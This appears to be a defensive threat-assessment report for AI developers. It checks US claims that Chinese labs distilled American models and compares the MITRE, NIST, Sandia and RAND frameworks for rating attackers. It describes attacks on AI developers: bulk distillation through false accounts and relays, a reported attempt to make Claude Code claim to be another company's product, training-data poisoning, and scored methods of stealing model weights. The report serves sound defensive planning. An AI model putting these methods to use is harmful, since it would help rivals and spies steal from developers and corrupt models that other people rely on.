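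The most specific reply came from Moonshot employee Randy Xia in July 2026, after Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Xia answered sarcastically that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a new frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim about K3.

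Given Xia's dates, Moonshot could not have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but the answers could have played a smaller role. Developers usually add distilled examples late in training, when the model already works, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its traffic to a new Claude model. Two weeks would be tight but possible. The agencies repeated the claim in September and wrote of "significant" Fable data without giving an amount.

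### Checking the advisory against the calendar

The agencies made some claims precise enough to test. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1. But most of the American models did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Before the first V3 and R1? | By mid-2025? |
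|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Roughly |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never sold models under those names, so the agencies may have meant the small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

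Part of the problem disappears if "V3" and "R1" include later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 up to V3.2 in December. V3.2 could have learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but R1 and anything else DeepSeek trained by the middle of the year could not. So either the period or the list is wrong.

The entry for MiniMax has a similar flaw. Its M2 model came out in October 2025, but the agencies say MiniMax improved it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November. Here too, the dates would fit a later version of the model. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. The dates for Alibaba and StepFun don't conflict in this way.

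A plausible explanation is that the agencies had records of which models each company had queried over a long period, and then attached the names of that company's best-known products. If so, the evidence of querying may be sound, but the claims about which models' answers were used to train which products are partly guesswork. A developer can tell from its logs that somebody collected answers, but not what they did with them.

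### How much to believe

The best-supported claim is that Chinese AI companies have extracted capabilities from American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported detailed evidence against three of the six companies, and other developers made similar accusations. Toner (2026), who researches US-China competition in AI and formerly served on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence for this claim.

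The agencies' agreement with Anthropic adds less evidence than it seems to. Anthropic's disclosure seven months earlier had already described prompts that ask a model to narrate its reasoning, MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, and relay networks with tens of thousands of accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cite the industry's disclosures for the relay networks. Where both accounts rest on Anthropic's logs, they count as one piece of evidence.

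The agencies add details that Anthropic's disclosure lacked. They accuse StepFun of spreading the work across a pool of employees' accounts. They also report that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product. These details may come from other developers or from secret intelligence. Either would make the agencies' account partly independent of Anthropic's, but readers cannot tell how independent it is.

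Distillation may have been important to how these companies develop AI, but its scale does not make it the "critical core." The agencies infer that bolder claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. DeepSeek trained V3 alone on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, and even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than one percent of that. Distilled examples could still matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples for one late stage of R1, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would be a sizeable addition to a set of that size.

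The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, since it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's report says that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments, so it would not be a full budget even without distillation.

The agencies' weakest claim is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as US intelligence analysts are supposed to, they meant a probability of 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, and treats the claim of government awareness as an inference.

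Knowing about an attack is also far from sponsoring it. In 2012, Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a scale of ten degrees of state responsibility, from attacks that a state forbids and tries to stop to attacks that its own forces carry out together with outsiders. A government that knows about an attack and does nothing is only at the third degree. An assessor should therefore list the six companies as rival developers. Listing them as state actors would imply that they use an intelligence service's methods, such as bribing staff or tampering with equipment, and a developer could spend heavily on defences against attacks that none of these companies has any record of trying.

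An assessor can also use that record to rank rivals by their activity rather than their fame. DeepSeek is the most famous of the six, and the agencies discuss it at the greatest length after their general findings. But in Anthropic's figures it accounts for less than one percent of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for about four fifths.

### What defeats attribution

Shared tools are the most common obstacle to attribution. Only about a third of the groups in ATT&CK have a technique that no other group uses, so a method rarely identifies its user. Attackers can also build on free software. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 that AI agents carried out largely by themselves. The attackers had assembled their tool from two public frameworks. Dream, the Israeli security firm that reported the attack, could not determine which AI model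 they had used.

That gap matters because a model's developer could search its records for whoever typed the instructions. The developer has no such records if the attackers downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines. Lee adds that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their products, so victims may be unable to get records even when attackers rent those models.

Rented infrastructure hides an attacker behind someone else's address. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a relay service that a Chinese contractor group had built. According to Lee, the group's employer had China's security ministry and armed forces among its clients. A victim who traced an attack through the relay would have found only the relay. But investigators who can examine such a service can use it to connect attacks that had looked unrelated. This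 relay had operated since 2018, so they could look in one place for links among eight years of attacks.

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to incriminate someone else. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' computers. It contained a hidden block of data that matched a tool used by Lazarus, the North Korean group. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that this block did not match the rest of the program, so somebody must have copied it in. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

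A false flag is much less believable in the distillation campaigns than at the Olympics, where one small forgery nearly misled the investigators. The sender's own software writes part of a request's metadata, so an impostor could have inserted a Moonshot employee's details to frame the Chinese laboratories. But the impostor would also have had to pay for 3.4 million exchanges and hope that Anthropic noticed the planted details. A rival laboratory that wanted the answers would prefer that nobody notice the exchanges.

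Attackers can also benefit from confusion about who is responsible without framing anyone in particular. If a laboratory buys access from a transfer station that also serves thousands of students, the developer can close the accounts but may never be able to tell which requests came from the laboratory.

### How well language models name the attacker

Language models might be useful for attribution because it involves comparing a new attack with thousands of reports about old ones. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on threat intelligence tasks that ranged from answering factual questions to naming the group behind an attack. The commercial models did better than the open ones, but even they performed poorly on attribution. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

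Even a high score could overstate a model's ability to attribute attacks. Tests of this kind typically take a published report, remove the group's name and ask the model to restore it. A human analyst has already chosen which facts belong in the report, which is a large part of the work of attribution. The model may also have seen the original report in training and be recalling the answer. The "correct" answer is usually a security firm's own attribution, so a model that repeats the firm's mistake is marked correct.

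The distillation campaigns would be even harder for a model to attribute, because the useful evidence is in private logs and payment records, and there is no public collection of solved cases to learn from. A model could help by searching the logs for accounts that share a template, or by suggesting explanations the team has overlooked. Letting it choose whom to name in a lawsuit would be reckless, because a fluent answer may reflect only which group has the most reports written about it.

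## Rating capability, intent and targeting with MITRE's method

A developer that knows a rival laboratory is behind 500 false accounts still has to compare that laboratory with the criminals, spies and employees on its list of threat actors to decide how much to spend on keeping the laboratory out. In Cyber Prep, the method that Bodeau and colleagues described in 2010, an organisation rates every actor from 1 to 5 on capability, intent and targeting. It then combines the three ratings into one threat level and aims for the matching level of preparedness.

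### The three factors and the five levels

Capability means an actor's resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Because it includes opportunity, an administrator of average skill who can open every folder may rate higher than a highly skilled outsider. Intent means the outcomes an actor seeks, the consequences it wants to avoid, and how much it cares about each. Targeting means how narrowly and persistently the actor aims at one organisation, programme or asset.

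| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Advanced | Very skilled and well resourced; creates its own openings for continuous, coordinated attacks | Cripple or destroy an organisation's work from inside its systems | Learns from earlier attacks; pursues one organisation through its staff, suppliers and partners |
| 4 Significant | Skilled, with the resources for several coordinated attacks | Impede critical work, or stay hidden inside the systems so as to do it later | Scouts one organisation and pursues particular information or people |
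| 3 Moderate | Moderate skill and resources; several successful attacks | Get or change particular information, or disrupt systems, from a foothold inside | Uses public information to pursue particular valuable organisations |
| 2 Limited | Limited skill and resources; one successful attack | Get important information or disrupt systems | Looks for easy victims within a class of valuable organisations |
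| 1 Unsophisticated | Very limited skill and resources | Disrupt, deface or misuse systems | May have no particular target |

Bodeau and colleagues also list typical actors and goals for each level. Level 1 covers amateur hackers who want to embarrass somebody. Level 2 covers activists, insiders, spammers and industrial spies, who act for profit or a cause. Level 3 covers organised criminals, patriotic hackers and some government bodies, which collect specific information and prepare for later attacks. Level 4 covers professional intelligence services, which want high-value information or a chance to impede critical work. Level 5 covers armed forces and the most capable terrorist groups, which try to destroy an organisation's ability to function.

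The intent scale measures both caution and ambition, which don't always rise together. Actors at levels 1 and 2 don't care whether anyone detects them. Those at level 4 care a great deal, but those at level 5 care only if exposure would stop them from finishing. A very cautious saboteur therefore fits level 4 for caution and level 5 for ambition.

### Five ways to combine the ratings

Bodeau and colleagues offer five rules for turning capability (C), intent (I) and targeting (T) into one threat level:

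1. Take the highest of the three, as a risk-averse organisation might.
2. Take the lowest, as a risk-tolerant organisation might.
3. Use capability alone.
4. Use intent alone.
5. Take the higher of capability and targeting, but never go above intent. As a formula, this is min(max(C, T), I). It is meant for organisations that expect strong intent to drive an actor to improve its capability or targeting.

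In one example, an extremist group wants to damage public infrastructure. It scouts possible victims online and chooses one known for poor security, so that it can use familiar attack tools and save its few new ones. The group rates 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. The five rules give 5, 3, 3, 5 and 4. The formula takes the higher of capability and targeting, which is 4, and the intent rating of 5 does not change that.

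In another case, a system administrator is angry that his employer did not hire his girlfriend and secretly leaks embarrassing information to the press. He rates 4 for capability, 3 for intent and 3 for targeting, and the rules give 4, 3, 4, 3 and 3. A long-standing ally with powerful cyber forces rates 5, 1 and 1, so the rules give 5, 1, 5, 1 and 1.

The table shows all eleven cases. It has no columns for the capability-alone and intent-alone rules because they would repeat the C and I columns.

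| Actor | C | I | T | Highest | Lowest | min(max(C, T), I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist who defaces a website | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Extremist group | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Untrained person fixated on an agency | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Disgruntled administrator | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Animal-rights group that exploits friendships | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Criminals who recruit insiders | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
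| Online extortion gang | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| State preparing for a future conflict | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Hostile state working through suppliers | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Close ally | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Partner state that recruits sympathisers | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The choice of rule affects the rating of every actor except the extortion gang. Taking the highest rating puts six of the eleven actors at level 5, which does little to help an owner decide whom to worry about. Taking the lowest puts no actor at level 5, and ranks a hostile state that has planted hidden software through a chip supplier no higher than the extortion gang.

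The administrator example also shows why an assessor should rate the individual rather than the type of actor. Bodeau and colleagues list insiders among the typical actors at level 2, but every rule puts this insider at level 3 or 4.

### Where the rules go wrong

Rating on capability alone puts a close ally at level 5. A defence ministry might accept this, since a government can change its intentions in a week but takes years to build a cyber force. Few companies, however, could afford to defend themselves against every capable state regardless of its intentions. Rating on intent alone gives a 5 to the person fixated on an agency, who has no training, no special access and no acquaintance who works there.

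Taking the lowest rating makes sense for attacks that require all three factors. An attacker with no skill will usually fail, but many attacks require no targeting. The criminals who mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters seem to have used whichever ones the owners had left open to the internet. If so, they would rate 1 for targeting and therefore 1 overall, however skilled they were.

The formula min(max(C, T), I) does not work as intended, because strong intent can never raise the result above the higher of the capability and targeting ratings. If strong intent builds ability, an actor rated 1 for capability, 5 for intent and 1 for targeting should become more dangerous, but the formula still gives 1. It returns the middle of the three ratings unless intent is the lowest, in which case it returns intent. The fixated person scores 3 only because their targeting rating is 3.

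Somebody with a grudge against AI companies in general, who would attack whichever was easiest, could plausibly rate 2 for capability, 5 for intent and 2 for targeting, and the formula gives that person a 2. This case is arguably more realistic than a 1, 5, 1, since a person determined to destroy a company is presumably targeting it. An assessor who expects the person to improve should forecast a higher capability rating and apply the formula to the forecast.

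Bodeau and colleagues don't recommend any one of the five. They think the choice reflects an organisation's attitude to risk and tolerance for uncertainty, and they did not want organisations to have to rebuild their existing processes around the method. But they do expect an organisation to use the same weighting for every adversary relevant to a particular function, or to the organisation as a whole. Otherwise the assessor could get almost any answer. For example, judging the ally by intent and the fixated person by capability gives both a 1, and swapping the criteria gives both a 5.

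### NIST's numbers and the trouble with averages

NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment rates capability, intent and targeting in almost the same words as MITRE, but it renames the levels and adds two sets of numbers.

| MITRE's level | NIST's label | 0–10 scale | 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very high | 10 | 96–100 |
| 4 | High | 8 | 80–95 |
| 3 | Moderate | 5 | 21–79 |
| 2 | Low | 2 | 5–20 |
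| 1 | Very low | 0 | 0–4 |

NIST prescribes no formula for combining the ratings for capability, intent and targeting, because organisations weight these factors differently. For combining two estimates of likelihood, however, it allows a weighted average, as well as taking the higher, the lower or only one of the two.

Averaging the ratings is unreliable because the levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. Suppose a spy rates 5, 3 and 2, and a gang rates 4, 4 and 1. On MITRE's numbers, the spy averages 3.3 and the gang 3, so the spy looks more dangerous. Replacing each level with the midpoint of its range on NIST's 0–100 scale gives the spy an average of 53.5 and the gang 59, so the gang looks more dangerous, although the levels assigned to each are the same.

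Marichal and Mesiar (2009) set out the general mathematics in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*. If all the factors share one scale of ordered labels, a rule that takes the highest, lowest or middle rating will rank actors the same way whatever increasing numbers are assigned to the labels, whereas the ranking from an average can change with the numbers chosen. MITRE's five rules all keep the same ranking because they only select or compare ratings and never add them.

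Marichal and Mesiar show that if each factor has its own independent scale, essentially only rules based on a single factor remain valid. It is hard to say in what sense a 4 for skill equals a 4 for determination. If MITRE had drawn the line between intent levels 4 and 5 slightly higher, the extremist group's highest rating might have been 4 instead of 5, with no change in the group. But the rules that remain are capability alone and intent alone, which put the ally and the fixated person at level 5. It seems better to accept MITRE's levels as a rough common scale and show the three separate ratings next to the combined one.

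Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) quote a security specialist who objects that subjective scores are just as subjective when written as numbers. They suggest counting something instead, such as attacks per month, but concede that most organisations still use labels for things like motive. A count of attacks would also miss skilled attackers who go unnoticed.

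Experts who rely on their own experience can reach very different results, so NIST recommends writing down the reason for each rating and illustrating each level with examples. These steps matter most for "moderate", which covers 59 of the 101 values on the larger scale.

MITRE combines the ratings into a level for the actor, whereas NIST uses them to judge how likely the actor is to start a particular attack. NIST does not expect an actor to try something it knows is beyond its ability, or something that would not achieve its aims. Judging each attack separately is often more useful than giving the actor a single level, because an intelligence service, for example, may be very likely to bribe an engineer for model weights but very unlikely to encrypt them for ransom. NIST also does not expect an actor to attack an organisation it isn't targeting, but this does not hold for criminals who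 scan the whole internet for open machines.

### Rating actors as they are or as they may become

Some organisations, which Bodeau and colleagues call "forward-leaning", assume that an actor whose intent and targeting exceed its capability will eventually acquire the capability. Others use the past as a guide to the future and rate only what they have seen.

The two attitudes lead to different interpretations of the same break-in. Suppose an intruder uses a well-known software flaw to copy one engineer's notes about a developer's computing cluster. A backward-looking assessor concludes that the intruder wanted the notes and has ordinary skills. A forward-looking assessor suspects that the notes will help in a later attempt on the model weights and that the intruder is keeping better methods in reserve. The extremist group is keeping its new attack tools in reserve, so a victim who judged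 it by its familiar tools would rate it too low.

The case for looking forward is that organisations rarely have current, reliable intelligence. According to Bodeau and colleagues, they know at best what they or their partners have already seen. Defences also take time to build, so a company that waits for an actor to show its full ability may be too late. The drawback is that no evidence could show that an intruder has no further abilities, so a company that always assumes the worst could mistake any password theft for the start of a state campaign.

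Bodeau and colleagues encourage a forward-looking attitude at the higher levels of preparedness, but they warn that public predictions about advanced attackers range from well informed to hyperbolic. An assessor can make forecasts easier to check by recording today's rating and the forecast separately, with a date. If an actor rated 2 was forecast to reach 4 within two years but still uses borrowed tools after three, the forecast was wrong, and the assessor should trust similar forecasts less.

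### The worst case for shared resources

Parts of an organisation can face different attackers while sharing computers. Suppose a company trains an unreleased model and runs a shop's customer-service chatbot on the same cluster, with one login system for both teams. The chatbot team expects pranksters and fraudsters at levels 1 to 3, while the research team expects an intelligence service at level 4.

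Bodeau and colleagues advise assuming the worst case for shared resources. The company should protect the login system against the highest-rated adversary that either team faces and all the methods such an adversary might use. For example, an intelligence service might try to reach the research team through a careless employee on the chatbot team. The company should also divide its network so that a break-in on one side doesn't spread to the other. Each team can then protect its own resources against its own adversaries, and the chatbot team doesn't have to work under the research team's restrictions.

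The worst case here is the actor with the highest overall score. The company doesn't have to base that score on the highest of the actor's three ratings. A risk-tolerant company could score each actor by its lowest rating and still design the login system for the actor with the highest score.

Protection against the most dangerous actor does not cover all the others. Bodeau and Graubart (2017) point out in *Cyber Prep 2.0*, a revision of the method, that different defences work against different adversaries, and they advise organisations to consider several adversary profiles instead of assuming the worst. For example, isolating model weights from the internet may hinder a spy but does not stop a rival from distilling the model through paid accounts.

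### What Cyber Prep 2.0 changed

The 2017 version keeps five classes of adversary but names them after what they do, from "cyber vandalism" to "cyber-supported strategic disruption". Bodeau and Graubart split intent into goals and timeframe. The goals are money, personal motives, geopolitical advantage and using one victim to reach another. The timeframe may be a single episode, a sustained campaign of months or years, or an effort with no planned end. They replace targeting with scope, which ranges from part of one organisation, such as its public website, to a whole nation.

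They leave capability until last because a determined actor with money can buy malware and knowledge of unpublished flaws. Capability can therefore change faster than an organisation's strategy. This gives assessors a specific reason to expect capability to grow, which the 2010 formula does not provide.

Their example is a large company with valuable secrets and connections to its customers' networks. It faces a former employee whose old password still works, a criminal group that wants to reach the customers, and a well-resourced team seeking economic advantage. The former employee is a reason to close old accounts promptly, and the criminals are a reason to coordinate with customers. The well-resourced team may justify redesigning the company's systems. A single threat level for the company would hide these differences.

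The stepping-stone goal is useful for AI suppliers. Without it, Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, might have considered only who would want its own files and overlooked attackers who wanted its customers' data. Bodeau and Graubart also suggest imagining, for each class of adversary, a news story six months from now about a successful attack, and asking how surprised the organisation's leaders would be. The revised method concentrates on outsiders, so a company worried about its own engineers needs another method.

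### Sandia's threat matrix

In *Categorizing Threat*, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia (2007) explain that most of the detailed information about the most capable attackers is classified, so power companies and other utilities can't use it to design defences. With a set of standard levels, an intelligence agency could tell a utility to expect a level 3 attacker without revealing which group it had in mind. Duggan and colleagues rate what attackers can do and leave out why they want to do it, because they thought existing methods paid too much attention to political and social motives.

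The matrix has two families of attributes, commitment and resources. Sandia National Laboratories' *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008) describes the eight levels in the table below. Level 1 is the most dangerous, so the scale is the reverse of MITRE's.

| Level | Access | Technical staff | Time to prepare | Intensity | Stealth | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
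| 1 | High | Hundreds | Years or decades | High | High | High | High |
| 2 | Medium | Many small groups | Years or decades | High | High | Medium | High |
| 3 | Medium | Many small groups | Months or years | High | High | High | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | Tens | Weeks or months | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| 5 | Medium | Tens | Weeks or months | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Low | Individuals | Weeks or months | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
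| 7 | Low | Tens | Months or years | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Individuals | Days or weeks | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A group's intensity is high if it would sacrifice its members' lives, medium if it would let them go to prison, and low if it won't risk their capture. Its access is high if it has an employee or a recruited insider in place, and medium if it uses blackmail or a break-in. These definitions are more concrete than MITRE's, so two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a group has tens of technicians than on whether its resources are "significant".

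Mateski and colleagues compared the two methods. With Sandia's matrix, the analyst only has to find the closest of eight rows, whereas MITRE's three factors allow 125 combinations. But only MITRE's method can describe actors with mixed ratings, such as the ally with high capability and low intent.

No row fits a lone engineer who already has access to valuable files, and this gap matters a great deal for AI companies. High access appears only at level 1, together with hundreds of technical staff and years of preparation. The closest match is probably level 6, which describes individuals working alone with little or no access. Linwei Ding, whose theft from Google is the best documented in the field, would therefore be hard to place. MITRE's method, by contrast, simply gives its angry administrator a 4 for capability.

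Sandia's matrix also gives little weight to skill that attackers buy. Mateski and colleagues exclude expertise from outside the group when they rate "knowledge", and they say money can strengthen an attacker without changing its level. They also assume that people working alone won't have high knowledge, because they can do little research or information sharing. Both choices are harder to defend given Bodeau and Graubart's point about markets for malicious software, and harder still given AI tools that supply expertise on demand.

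### What the levels miss about AI systems

MITRE's levels date from 2010, when stealing from an organisation's computers usually meant getting into them. Intent at levels 3, 4 and 5 involves a foothold or a continuing presence in the victim's systems, which a rival distilling a model doesn't need because it can get the answers through the developer's own API. Level 2 requires no foothold, but it describes actors who don't care about detection, and the companies accused of distillation went to great lengths to avoid being detected. No level of intent fits these companies, and an assessor who relied on the list of typical actors, which puts industrial espionage at level 2, would underrate them.

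Theft of model weights is also hard to place on the intent scale. An intelligence service that wants only a copy of the weights is trying to obtain specific, critical information, which is level 3 intent. Levels 4 and 5 are for actors who want to impede or destroy the victim's work. A company that used intent alone, or the lowest of the three ratings, would therefore give the service a 3 at most, even though the theft might be the worst thing that could happen to the company. But Bodeau and colleagues' own list of typical goals puts obtaining high-value information at level 4. An assessor should settle this conflict before rating any actor.

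Actors who poison training data can rate low for capability and targeting and still do widespread harm. Someone who posted a few hundred poisoned documents on public websites and waited for any developer to copy them might rate only 1 or 2 for capability and 1 for targeting. Most of the rules would put this person near the bottom, although the documents could affect several companies' models at once. An altered model could also remain useful to an attacker who no longer had any access to the developer's systems, and an assessor should count that as a continuing presence.

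The capability scale measures an actor's ability to attack, not its ability to use what it steals. A gang and a rival laboratory might be equally good at breaking into a network, but only the laboratory could use a stolen training method. The assessor can account for this under intent, since an actor has less reason to steal something it can neither use nor sell.

An AI developer can fill these gaps by extending the existing method. In their 2018 survey of threat models for the Department of Homeland Security, Bodeau and colleagues found that no existing framework met the needs of a programme on financial security, so they extended one. NIST likewise expects organisations to adapt its scales and add their own examples. A developer could add "collects answers in bulk through false accounts and changes route when blocked" to intent level 3, and "wants a complete copy of an unreleased model"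 to level 4. It should add these examples before rating any actors, because an assessor who already has a suspect in mind may be tempted to write the definition to fit that suspect.

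## Rating attackers by the resources of an operation

MITRE describes capability with words such as "limited" and "significant", which assessors can easily interpret differently. In its study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) instead used numbers to sort attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and access behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same definitions in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

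### The five levels

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools and servers | Lone professionals; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies |
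| OC3, insiders | Fewer people with less skill | Not given | Much less | Access to sensitive systems | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

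The figures are rough upper limits, so a gang of six with $300,000 falls under OC3. At OC4 and OC5, the team includes hackers as well as people who recruit informants or break into buildings.

The scale rates operations, and one state can mount operations at several levels. An intelligence service might spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to steal one laboratory's model weights, which is an OC5 operation. At the same time, it might send ordinary phishing e-mails to a thousand companies, which is OC2 or even OC1. RAND thinks the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Some of the levels' titles obscure this by naming a type of attacker, such as "cybercrime syndicates", but RAND says the definition overrides the title.

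An assessor with a list of actors needs to place them on a scale of operations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations up to OC3. The rating is the highest level an actor reaches, and a particular company may face a lower one. For example, an actor capable of OC5 may mount only an OC2 operation against a firm that sells a customer-service chatbot. How much the actor will commit depends on how badly it wants something the firm has, so the assessor still needs MITRE's ratings of intent and targeting.

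### Scoring 38 ways to steal weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND asked the experts how feasible each of the 38 methods was at each of the five levels. It then showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, because RAND had encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score could reflect either agreement or lack of attention. The final scores represent a rough centre of opinion, though RAND disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible for a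 group known to have carried it out.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are eight of the 38 methods, with RAND's scores:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a software flaw for which a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
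| Finding and using a flaw that nobody has reported | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Takeover by a military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score refers to one operation against an average technology company that has only widely available protections. A company with better security than average should therefore expect lower scores for many methods. For methods designed to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the company has that defence.

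RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remained. The 5 for tricking an employee therefore means that a gang has a better than 80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them. If a theft takes three steps and each independently has a 70 percent chance of working, the whole theft has only about a 34 percent chance.

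RAND counts eight methods that are feasible only at OC4 or OC5, but its table lists nine that score 1 from OC1 to OC3 and higher at OC4 or OC5. RAND may have left out military takeover, which scores 1 even at OC4. The others include sending spies to apply for jobs, breaking in with armed force, and reading secrets from the signals that equipment leaks. Most of the nine require a state's power or patience more than exceptional hacking skill.

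RAND gave distillation a 2 at both OC3 and OC4, a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, which now looks out of date. The campaigns that Anthropic and US agencies later described suggest that a rival company with enough accounts can do better, although collecting millions of answers doesn't guarantee a good copy of the model. The experts agreed that they were very unsure about attacks specific to AI, and RAND marked those scores as likely to change quickly.

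### The second panel, on algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. They listed 44 methods, and count 38 as coming from the earlier study and six as new. The new methods include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know.

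The panel's main concern was human intelligence, which means getting secrets by bribing, pressuring or befriending people, or by planting agents. The panel's make-up may partly explain this, since three members specialised in such attacks and only one in AI research. But the known cases support the concern. Linwei Ding was an employee, and so is the man accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI.

The methods the panel considered open even to OC1 attackers, such as using exposed passwords, depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. One of them is tampering with shared software. In the torchtriton case, the attacker only had to publish a package under the right name. In 2024 RAND gave amateurs a 1 for tampering with outside code that a developer builds on, whereas the 2026 panel rated such attacks as highly feasible at every level. Opinion may have shifted as these attacks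 became more common. The asset also matters, because insights are spread over researchers' laptops, where a malicious package may reach them, while weights can stay on guarded servers.

The difference could also come from how the second study produced its scores. Its experts answered yes or no to whether a method was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a scale of 1 to 5. A high score may therefore show that most experts said yes, rather than that the method is likely to succeed. If everyone on a panel thinks a method works half the time and calls it feasible, it would presumably get a 5 in the second study, but a 50 percent chance earns a 3 in the first. An assessor shouldn't compare the two sets of scores row by row. The rows also don't fully match, since the 2026 list leaves out password cracking and distillation, for example, and adds seduction.

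### One attempt or many

RAND's scores are for a single operation, but a company may face many in a year. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. This is true whether one attacker tries 20 times or 20 attackers each try once.

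This is a problem for RAND's lowest score. RAND calls methods that score 1 "likely infeasible", but the score covers everything up to 20 percent.

| Chance per attempt | RAND's score | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 67% | 99% |

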